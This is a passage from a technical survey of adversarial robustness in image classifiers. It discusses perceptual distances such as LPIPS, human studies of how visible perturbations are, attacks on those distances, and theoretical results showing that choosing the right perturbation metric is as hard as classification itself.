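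This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is not quite a metric, because two different pictures could have the same activations and a distance of zero. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, also weighted the channels, learning the weights from people's judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the unweighted version also tracks those judgements well and doesn't require collecting them.

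### The human test of LPIPS

To find out how visible adversarial changes are, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of photographs. One picture appeared for a second, then a blank screen for 250 milliseconds, then the other picture for a second. Participants answered "same" or "different". They answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, which gives a baseline for the other results.

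The photographs came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The team tested seven attacks, each with a small, a medium and a large bound. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, limit the change by its LPIPS distance. PPGD takes repeated steps and pulls the picture back when it exceeds the bound, while LPA adds a penalty for exceeding it. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called different.

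| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 levels of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression values | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small displacements of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

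Participants reported a change in 39% of pairs at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which many papers treat as imperceptible. A side-by-side comparison might give a higher figure, because the blank screen between images removes the flicker that would draw the eye to a change.

For each attack and bound, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that people reported as different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet, higher than with any other network they tried. Their slides give 0.88 for L2. Even a network with random weights did better than L2, so part of the advantage seems to come from the network's structure rather than its training.

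The gap between 0.94 and 0.88 is weak evidence that LPIPS tracks what people notice better than L2 does. Seven attacks at three bounds give 21 points. If those points were independent, the rough 95% intervals would overlap, running from 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and from 0.72 to 0.95 for L2. But the points aren't really independent. Within each attack, a larger bound makes the change both more visible and larger in almost any distance, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get.

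A more serious limitation is that the correlation uses averages over many photographs. If participants report 42% of recoloured pairs as different, every picture might have a 42% chance of detection, or the change might be obvious in some pictures and invisible in the rest. Because of masking, the defender needs a separate perturbation set for each picture, and the correlation does not show whether LPIPS correctly ranks individual pairs, or two photographs under the same attack.

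The two LPIPS-limited attacks suggest that LPIPS distance sometimes does not track what people notice. At a bound of 0.5, participants reported a difference in 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs, although the same network measured the distance in both. The comparison isn't clean, because the bound is only an upper limit and PPGD may have used less of it. Still, a defender who sets an LPIPS bound of 0.5 has to allow for LPA, the more visible attack.

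### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures by comparing a network's activations on them. Tiny changes to a picture can move those activations a long way, which is why adversarial examples exist. A learned distance like LPIPS can therefore fail in the same way as the classifier it is supposed to help protect.

An image distance can be large for an invisible change, in which case the budget excludes something an attacker could use. It can also be small for a conspicuous change, in which case the budget allows pictures that nobody would accept as copies of the original.

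Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the first kind of failure. They used the BAPPS dataset, in which people saw a small reference picture and two distorted versions of it and chose the version that looked more similar to the reference. They kept only the 12,227 cases where everyone asked had agreed, then altered the preferred version very slightly until the distance ranked it as less similar to the reference than the other version.

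Their strongest attack took up to 30 small gradient steps, changed each pixel value by at most about 4 levels out of 255, and needed access to the inner workings of the distance. Another attack used only the distance's scores and changed a single pixel by trial and error. In the table below, WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are two other learned measures. The flipped shares cover only the cases where the distance agreed with people before the attack, and the last column combines the agreement and gradient-step columns.

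| Distance | Agreed with people before the attack | Flipped by gradient steps | Flipped by one pixel | Still in agreement after gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG, a larger network) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

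LPIPS is clearly better than L2 on ordinary distortions but clearly worse under attack. L2 holds up because, by the triangle inequality, a change to a picture cannot alter its L2 distance from the reference by more than the L2 size of the change, and these changes are small in L2. The successful attacks on AlexNet-based LPIPS reversed the order by altering the pictures by a root-mean-square average of only 1.3 levels out of 255. However, a distance can be stable without being inaccurate. DISTS agreed with people almost as often as LPIPS and resisted the gradient attack best of all, though changing one pixel was enough to flip two thirds of its rankings.

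Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible based on their own inspection and the average pixel error. This is plausible for the gradient attack, because most of its changes were smaller than changes that participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues rarely reported. It is much less plausible for the one-pixel attack, because a single bright dot in a 64 by 64 picture can be easy to see.

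An attacker may not know which distance the defender uses, so Ghildyal and Liu tested whether attacks on one distance also fool others. They fooled AlexNet-based LPIPS by displacing pixels slightly, kept 2,726 pictures whose changes looked invisible to them, and tested other distances on the same pictures. Between 2% and 31% of correct rankings flipped, depending on the distance. When they added 20 gradient steps against LPIPS, the range rose to between 10% and 43%. Attacks therefore carry over from one distance to another, but they fail more often than they succeed. One distance in the test, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the pictures to resist attacks, yet 21% of its correct rankings flipped with the displaced pixels alone and 33% with the combined attack.

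*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the second kind of failure. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors, with a picture's vector close to its caption's. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it step by step to bring its CLIP vector as close as possible to that of a photograph. The result was adversarial noise that did not resemble the photograph. A limit on CLIP distance could therefore allow pictures that look nothing like the original, if an attacker searches for them.

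### Distances trained to resist attack

The obvious remedy is to harden the distance as one would harden a classifier. *R-LPIPS* (2023) presents a version of LPIPS made this way, by adversarial training on the BAPPS judgements. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, went further and built a distance with a mathematical guarantee. Their network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input. If the distance is simply the Euclidean distance between outputs, then for a reference $r$ and a picture $x$ altered by $\delta$:

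$$\Big|\, \|f(r) - f(x+\delta)\|_2 - \|f(r) - f(x)\|_2 \,\Big| \le \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

If one picture is closer to the reference than another by a margin $m$, no change to the closer picture with an L2 size below $m$ can reverse the order. The guarantee covers every such change, including those that no known attack finds. But it is stated in L2, the norm whose failings made people look for a better distance. It is no use for a slightly rotated photograph, which lies far outside any small L2 ball. The guarantee also restricts the distance itself, because two pictures that are close in L2 cannot be far apart in the outputs of $f$, however different they look.

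According to Croce and colleagues, both R-LPIPS and LipSim lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered pictures. They tried a different approach, which starts from an ordinary CLIP image network $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and trains a copy $\phi$ to give nearly the same vectors even when an attacker alters the picture:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \Big]$$

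This training needs no human judgements or class labels. The distance between two pictures is then $\sqrt{1 - s}$, where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Without the square root, the distances can break the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, $1 - s$ gives distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which break it, while $\sqrt{1 - s}$ gives 0.71, 0.71 and 1.22, which satisfy it.

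Croce and colleagues tested the result on NIGHTS, another dataset in which people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a reference. One ordinary CLIP model agreed with people in 85.1% of cases, but agreement fell to 0.0% when the attacker changed the reference by up to 4/255. The hardened copy agreed in 91.1% of cases without an attack, 71.8% under the same attack, and 70.6% under an L2 attack that was not part of its training. The gain on unaltered pictures is unusual, since hardening a classifier normally lowers its accuracy. A plausible reason is that the training removes sensitivity to faint patterns that people disregard.

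The results on BAPPS are much weaker. The same hardened model agreed with people in 74.1% of cases without an attack but only 20.3% under the L-infinity attack, below the roughly 50% expected by chance. Each comparison in BAPPS uses distorted versions of one picture, with blur or noise for example, whereas the pictures in NIGHTS differ in pose, colour, shape or number of objects. The BAPPS results are therefore more relevant to what people notice.

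All these tests face a regress, because researchers need a limit on what counts as imperceptible before they can check whether a distance survives imperceptible attacks. They use a small Lp ball, which is reasonable for the changes it covers, since participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues reported few changes of 4/255. But a distance that withstands every change inside the ball could still fail on a slight rotation, recolouring or other change outside it that people would miss.

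### Looking similar and looking the same

In BAPPS and NIGHTS, people judge which of two pictures is more similar to a reference. They can do this even when both pictures plainly differ from the reference, so a distance can score well without indicating where differences become visible. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested detection more directly. They gave 45 image networks the simple patterns that vision scientists use, such as a small patch of faint stripes on a plain grey background, and measured the angle between each network's outputs for the pattern and for the plain background.

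If a network's distance matched human detection, it would give patterns at the edge of visibility the same small distance, whether their stripes were coarse or fine. Cai and colleagues found that none of the networks did this. Some gave a distance of zero for most patterns near the human threshold. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded very inconsistently as the stripes became finer. Every network lost sensitivity at low brightness, as people do, but lost it faster.

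The networks came closest to human vision on masking, which is encouraging because no Lp norm can represent masking. DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, resembled human vision most closely overall.

Cai and colleagues had to choose how many pixels fill a degree of the visual field, and a different choice would shift the comparison somewhat. They also had to feed the networks finer values than an ordinary image file can store, because the rounding in 8-bit pictures is often larger than the smallest contrast people can detect. This finer sensitivity weakens the argument that differences too small for the file format to store are automatically invisible. They tested ordinary networks, not hardened copies like those of Croce and colleagues, so it is an open question whether hardening also brings a network closer to human detection thresholds.

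### Measuring the threat to the label

Visibility may not be what the defender needs to measure at all, if the aim is only to exclude changes that alter the true class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure for this purpose, called projected displacement. For a picture $x$, they take up to 50 representative training pictures from every other class. Each of these pictures $\tilde{x}$ defines an "unsafe" direction, the straight line in pixel space that leads from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. The score of a change $\delta$ depends on how far it moves along the worst of these lines:

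$$d_{PD}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

The inner product $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the length of the change along the line. A change that fades $x$ halfway into one of the pictures $\tilde{x}$ scores at least 1, roughly the cut-off Muthukumar and colleagues use between safe and unsafe changes.

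A photograph of a rose hip illustrates the measure. Four changes to it each have an L-infinity size of 240/255, so L-infinity cannot separate them. On the new measure, strong colour saturation scores 0.38, heavy noise 0.82, and a change that turns the photograph into a picture of another class 3.16. Motion blur scores 1.30, so the cut-off wrongly counts it as unsafe, even though the blurred picture still shows a rose hip.

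In a larger test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied corruptions such as fog, blur and compression to 5,000 photographs, in 150 combinations of type and severity. For each distance, they compared the corruptions' average scores with those for replacing a photograph with one of a different class. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements from NIGHTS, both allowed a cut-off that admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the replacements, but L-infinity did not. Like the LPIPS study, this test compared averages, which can hide errors on single pictures such as the blurred rose hip.

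Projected displacement has practical advantages over a learned distance. It needs no pre-trained network, and its perturbation sets are convex, so an attack program can easily pull a picture back inside the limit. It is not a metric, since a change and its exact reverse can have different scores. It also doesn't measure visibility, because all four changes to the rose hip are obvious. Some variants depend on the task. One ignores changes to the background, and another gives more weight to confusion between closely related classes.

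The formula above is an approximation based on training pictures. In the exact version, Muthukumar and colleagues use every direction that eventually leads to another class and divide by the distance to the class boundary in that direction. They prove that any two pictures with different true labels have a score of at least 1, so a classifier can be robust to all changes that score below 1 without misclassifying any picture. But computing the exact score requires the true class boundaries, and a defender who had those could already classify every picture correctly.

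## Is finding the right metric as hard as solving the classification task?

Other measures besides projected displacement also need the true class boundaries in order to be exact. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that any distance that perfectly separates label-preserving changes from label-changing ones can be turned into a perfect classifier.

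Their proof uses a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, an idealised human judge who gives every possible input its true class. Inputs that people could not label, such as television static in a digit-reading task, go into a "garbage class". A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input of the same class is nearer than any input of another class:

$$\mathcal{O}(x) = \mathcal{O}(x_1) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

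This requirement is demanding because the metric must place a photograph of a black cat asleep on a sofa nearer to one of a white kitten in the snow than to one of a black dog asleep on the same sofa. The idea that the oracle has its own distance for judging similarity appeared earlier, in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016).

### Why an aligned distance and a perfect classifier are equally hard to build

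In Lemma 4, Tramèr and colleagues state that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier $f$ with $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ for every input. The proof has to show that each can be used to construct the other.

A defender who has an aligned distance can classify any picture correctly using one labelled example of each class. The defender measures the distance from the new picture to each example and gives the picture the label of the nearest one. If the picture is a cat, the cat example is the only one of the same class, so by the definition of alignment it is the nearest, and the label is right. An aligned distance and ten labelled photographs, one for each class, would therefore be enough to classify every picture in CIFAR-10 correctly.

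Suppose instead that the defender has a perfect classifier $f$. The distance between two pictures can then be defined as 0 when $f$ gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Any two cats are at distance 0, and any cat and dog are at distance 1, so this distance is aligned.

It is not strictly a metric, because two different cats are at distance 0. A 0-1-2 metric like the one for pictures that people cannot tell apart fixes this, if 1 is now the distance between different pictures of the same class. An attacker with a budget of 1 may then replace a cat with any other cat.

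The problem remains hard without a metric. Suppose the defender has only a test for whether one picture is a label-preserving alteration of another, however large the alteration. The defender could then label a new picture correctly by testing it against one example from each class. The hard part is therefore specifying all label-preserving changes, whether with a distance or in some other way.

The lemma only compares the difficulty of two tasks, so it doesn't prove that an aligned distance is impossible. It also doesn't rule out distances that are nearly aligned. Suppose there are two classes, and someone draws at random a picture, another picture from its class and a picture from the other class. If a distance places the other class's picture closer to the first 5% of the time, the nearest-example rule makes mistakes 5% of the time, averaged over the choice of examples. Such a distance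 is about as useful as a good classifier, and presumably about as hard to find.

### What goes wrong with a misaligned distance

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above it. The input 0.45 belongs to A, but it is closer to 0.55, which belongs to B, than to 0, which belongs to A. The distances are 0.10 and 0.45. Ordinary distance is therefore misaligned with the classes even in this simple task.

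With a budget of 0.2, a classifier that is robust around 0.45 must label everything from 0.25 to 0.65 as A, so it mislabels 0.55. With a budget of 0.04, it only has to be robust from 0.41 to 0.49, which doesn't force any mistakes. But the classifier could then label 0.1 as B and still count as robust around 0.45, even though every point from 0.1 to 0.45 belongs to class A.

Tramèr and colleagues give the two failures separate names. In a sensitivity adversarial example, the model changes its answer although the true class is the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the true class changes and the model keeps its answer. What separates a safe budget from an unsafe one is the size of the smallest change that moves $x$ from its class $y$ to another real class, leaving aside the garbage class $\bot$:

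$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

On the line, the distance to the boundary is 0.05 for the input 0.45 but 0.4 for the input 0.1, so a separate budget for each input would cover much more than a single budget for all of them. But setting those budgets exactly requires knowing where the boundary is.

A defender can also fail to notice that a budget is too large. Suppose the true class changes from A to B at 0.5, and all the training and test data lie between 0 and 0.45 or between 0.9 and 1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.67 labels all the data correctly, even after any change of up to 0.2. Its reported robust accuracy is 100%, but it misclassifies every input between 0.5 and 0.67.

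### How easily can a small change turn one digit into another?

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such errors on MNIST. Their program took a test digit and searched for a close match among the training digits of other classes, including slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies. For L-infinity, it then blended the test digit towards this match as far as the budget allowed. For L0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried copying only some clusters, since one stroke may be enough to turn a 3 into a 5. The successful L0 changes affected 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

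One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | People changed the label, automated alterations | People changed the label, alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
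| L0 | 55% | not listed |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People never changed the label of an unaltered digit. Mądry and colleagues used the budget of 0.3 for their MNIST network. Typical changes of that size leave a digit readable, but a guarantee has to hold for the worst change in the perturbation set, so the budget has to be judged by that change too.

A network from 2019 came with a proof that it gave the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the automated alterations of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 60% of the time (the detailed results give 63%). On the alterations made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

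The proof is correct, and the network behaves as the proof guarantees. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so after a change of up to 0.4, a black pixel is still at most about 0.4 and a white one at least about 0.6. Rounding every pixel to black or white would restore the original digit almost exactly. A program can therefore recover the original digit from an image that people read as a different digit, but in this task the correct label is by definition the one people give.

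Other defences of the period failed in the same way. Binary-ABS, an MNIST model with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, agreed with people on 8% of the automated alterations that had changed the label people gave. An undefended network agreed on 51%. This follows partly from logic, because a network that keeps its answer for every change within 0.4 must be wrong whenever such a change alters the true class. The experiment also showed that these class-altering changes exist for many digits and that people can find them fairly easily.

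The standard test misses the problem because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an endless supply of such digits might not include the ones they made. Tidy data can also contain misleading regularities. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and barely changes under small alterations, but it is a poor guide to whether people would read an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree more with people, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

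### A metric for visibility and a cautious budget

Döttling and colleagues call finding metrics aligned with human perception an open research question. Lemma 4 is a discouraging answer for a complete account of label-preserving change. It has no comparable implication for imperceptible change, which depends on what people can see and not on the task.

A visible-difference predictor can estimate whether people would notice a faint pattern without any information about cats and dogs. Even a perfect visibility metric would not be enough to build a classifier, because if a new photograph of a cat looks different from every labelled photograph, the metric does not determine its class. So the lemma is no reason to think that a visibility metric is as hard to build as a classifier, although it may be hard for other reasons.

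A budget based on visibility should preserve the label of a clear picture, but it may not preserve the label of a borderline one. Someone could turn a cat into a dog through thousands of steps, each too small to notice. At some step people must stop answering "cat", which means an imperceptible change has altered the label. In practice, people would probably hesitate or disagree over a long stretch of the sequence.

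A defender can also choose a cautious budget. On the line, a budget of 0.04 is safe for every input more than 0.04 from the boundary, and a defender can know this from a rough lower bound on the distance to the boundary. However, this budget leaves many harmless changes uncovered. Tramèr and colleagues call for more careful selection of bounds, but they also found that even MNIST networks trained at a budget of 0.1 or less agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on larger alterations that change the label. Those alterations lie outside the training budget, so the cautious guarantee still holds even though training made the network worse on them.

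### Does the trade-off appear in photographs?

In 2020, MNIST was the only image task on which networks withstood changes large enough for this experiment. Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the same trade-off would appear on other tasks once training improved. In their ImageNet example, an L2 change of size 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size left the goldfinch recognizable. Such replacements are possible in any set of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

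Two years later, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, examined larger budgets on CIFAR-10. They call an altered picture oracle-invariant if people would keep the original label and oracle-sensitive if they would not. By their inspection, changes of 8/255 were imperceptible, changes of 16/255 could produce either kind of picture, and changes of 32/255 often changed the label. One picture of a frog, altered by 16/255, looks partly like a deer, yet adversarial training teaches the network to label it "frog".

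With standard adversarial training, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute such drops to the conflict over labels, but that is probably only part of the explanation. With another training method, TRADES, the network trained at 16/255 was less accurate than the one trained at 8/255 even under attacks of 16/255 (10% versus 19%), so the training itself seems to have gone badly.

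Their remedy is to train differently on the two kinds of picture. People can't label millions of altered pictures during training, so Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own answers under large attacks in place of human labels. To produce alterations that should keep the label, they penalize LPIPS distance. LPIPS could separate the two kinds when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used the usual AlexNet. This fits Lemma 4 rather well, since the distance became useful for labels only when a better classifier supplied the activations.

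### People's own accuracy on attacked pictures

The next test used the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained what was then the most robust network on this benchmark (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). It classified 73.71% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong.

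The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four human labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy under the attack would be 90.46%.

That figure is a rough estimate, based on three people from the research team and an untested assumption about the pictures they did not see. The pictures they did see were a difficult selection. The network's accuracy without any attack was 93.68%, so it must have failed on roughly 630 of them before anyone altered them. The labellers' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered versions, so the attack clearly made a difference. The 90% figure is not a limit on human robustness, because the attack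 was aimed at the network, and one aimed at the people might have fooled them more often.

The trade-off therefore occurs in photographs at the usual budget, but it explains only a minority of the failures. People could still label 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures by the team's rule. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench catalogue at this budget.

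How often an attack changes the label people give a picture depends on which network the attacker targets. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to add what looks like noise, but Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on robust networks can make a picture resemble the target class. A study that uses only attacks on ordinary networks may therefore miss pictures within the budget that people would label differently.

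Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports the same effect with a robust model for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Changes within 8/255 switched the model's classification of one picture from house to road and of another from sea to mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. This is weak evidence because it comes from two selected pictures and one audience, but it is consistent with the larger study.

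People notice changes to an image well before the changes are large enough to alter its label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that observers' success rate in identifying altered images was over 80% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but poor at small budgets.

### What small budgets leave uncovered

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined how four robust ImageNet networks, trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, behave outside that budget. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that two of the networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

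Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture gave opposite answers and each person had to side with one of them. One network could still have done much better than the others, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to people.

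Reznik and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of robustness within the budget. Training on small changes to natural photographs does not directly teach a model where the class boundaries should lie further away, just as robustness from 0.41 to 0.49 does not determine how the model behaves at 0.1.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large changes to images that destroyed the visible object, while the network kept its original answer with nearly full confidence. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The only direct human evidence is a pilot with five people, and most of the pictures seem to end up in a garbage class that nobody could label. Tramèr and colleagues require an invariance adversarial example to show another real class, so these pictures do not qualify. They do show that a complete account of label-preserving change would also need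 the boundary of the garbage class.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how many such pictures a network accepts. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a network assigned to one CIFAR-10 class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Across 18 networks, the accepted images varied in fewer directions when robust accuracy was higher, but even for the most robust network they varied in far more directions than natural photographs do.

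Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires networks to match human concepts much more closely, which is similar to Lemma 4. Their comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people would also call pictures other than natural photographs a cat, including a cat with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. The correlation across networks also doesn't show that reducing the dimension alone would make a network robust.

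## What is lost if the metric is fixed only after training?

Even if researchers could write down the correct metric, a defender might learn it only after training the model. Döttling and colleagues prove that, for a task they construct, this delay means the defender needs a much larger model.

What matters is the order of the choices. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a reply that beats it, but no single move beats all three. Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of metrics the attacker may choose from. For the task in the theorem, it is true that

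$$\forall d \in \mathcal{C}\;\;\exists\, h \text{ small}:\; h \text{ is robust in } d$$

but false that

$$\exists\, h \text{ small}\;\;\forall d \in \mathcal{C}:\; h \text{ is robust in } d$$

The true statement lets the model $h$ depend on the metric $d$, while the false one requires a single model to work for every metric.

The word "small" is essential, because a defender who stored all the training data could wait for the metric, train only then, and lose nothing by learning it late. Training before the metric is known hurts the defender only if the finished model keeps less information than the data contained. The theorem therefore limits the size of the model.

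### Metrics that protect some features

The inputs in this task are lists of $n$ features. A weighted Hamming metric sets a price $w_i$ for each feature and adds up the prices of the features that differ between two inputs:

$$\Delta_w(x,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq z_i]$$

The attacker must keep the total weight of the changed features below 1. Döttling and colleagues assign weight 1 to each feature in a chosen set $T$ of protected features and weight $1/n$ to every other feature. The attacker therefore can't change any protected feature but can change all the others at once, because their weights add up to less than 1. The weight doesn't depend on how much a feature changes, so the attacker can change the unprotected features by any amount.

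The class $\mathcal{C}$ contains a different metric for each set $T$ of a given size $t$. All of them are proper metrics. The distance is zero only for identical inputs because every feature has a positive weight. The triangle inequality holds because, for any third input $y$, a feature that differs between $x$ and $z$ must also differ between $x$ and $y$ or between $y$ and $z$.

### Three encrypted features

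In an example with $n = 3$ features and two classes, 0 and 1, each feature is an encryption of the class under its own secret key. Encryption adds fresh randomness, so two encryptions of the same class look unrelated, and a model cannot just memorise which ones stand for 1. It needs a key, and each key is very long ($\ell$ bits). Every metric being considered protects two features and lets the attacker replace the third.

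Suppose the defender knows during training that features 2 and 3 are the protected ones. Storing key 2 is then enough, because the model can decrypt feature 2 and get the right class whatever the attacker does to feature 1.

A defender who doesn't know the metric before training, and whose model has room for only one key, must still choose which key to store. If the model holds key 1, the attacker chooses the metric that protects features 2 and 3, then replaces feature 1 with an encryption of the opposite class. This is a change of size 1/3, well within the budget, and the model decrypts the wrong answer. Features 2 and 3 still contain the right class, but they are noise to the model without their keys, so it cannot detect the change. An attacker who doesn't know which key the model holds can try the three features in turn.

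A model with all three keys decrypts everything and takes a majority vote. The attacker can corrupt only one vote, so the model is right under every metric in the class without having to identify the one the attacker chose. With two keys, the model can compare two answers. If they disagree, the input has been altered, but the model cannot determine which answer is correct.

| Keys in the model | Model size | Metric known during training | Attacker chooses the metric after training |
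|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\ell$ | Always right | Fooled, with no sign of tampering |
| 2 | $2\ell$ | Always right | Can detect tampering but not always find the class |
| 3 | $3\ell$ | Always right | Always right, by majority vote |

The same reasoning applies when the attacker may alter up to $k$ features. A model with $k+1$ keys can always read at least one unaltered feature, so it can detect any misleading change. With $2k+1$ keys, the unaltered features always outnumber the altered ones, so the model can rely on a majority vote.

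Döttling and colleagues define two standards that match this difference. A strongly robust classifier stays accurate under attack, while a weakly robust one may reject an input as suspicious, as long as the attacker cannot make it confidently give the opposite answer. Their impossibility result applies even to the weaker standard, so adding a detector for suspicious inputs does not make a model robust if it is too small.

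### Keys that cannot be compressed

The three-feature version assumes that a model stores either a whole key or nothing useful, but a defender might instead keep part of every key or find a shorter way to decrypt. Forging a feature is also a problem for the attacker, because it means encrypting the opposite class, which requires the large key in ordinary secret-key encryption.

Public-key encryption solves the attacker's problem. Each of the $n$ features now has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key for decrypting. The public keys are small, so the attacker can hold all of them and produce any number of genuine or forged samples.

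Döttling and colleagues base each secret key on a random string of $\ell$ bits to stop the defender from compressing the keys. The public key contains a short fingerprint of this string, computed with a hash function. Decrypting a message requires a string with that fingerprint. Under the usual assumption about such hash functions, nobody can feasibly find two strings with the same fingerprint, so anyone who can decrypt the message must have the original string.

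They prove a stronger property, which they call key-knowledge security. If the data stored in a model let it distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than chance, an efficient program can extract the entire secret key from the model. Storing only a fragment of the key would therefore not noticeably help the model distinguish them. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of the learning-with-errors problem. It covers only classifiers that run in a reasonable time, because one with unlimited computing power could break the encryption without storing any key.

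Under key-knowledge security, a model with room for only $k$ secret keys can rely on at most $k$ features. If it relied on $k+1$, someone could extract $k+1$ keys from it, each made of $\ell$ random bits, for a total of $(k+1)\ell$ bits. Random bits cannot be compressed, so the model would have to be about that large. If it were 1,000 bits too short, the chance of recovering all the keys would be at most $2^{-1000}$.

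For the task to count as learning, the keys must be recoverable from labelled samples. Döttling and colleagues cut the keys into pieces and use the pieces as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each sample includes one random point on the polynomial's curve. Enough samples determine the polynomial, and hence all the keys, just as two points determine a straight line. The impossibility proof skips this step and gives the keys to the learner directly, which only makes the defender's job easier. The defender in the theorem has enough data and understands the task, but it doesn't know the metric and lacks the space to prepare for every possible one.

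### How the attacker finds the features a model relies on

The attacker only needs to flip features one at a time, submit the resulting samples and read the answers, without looking inside the model. Flipping a feature means replacing it with an encryption of the opposite class.

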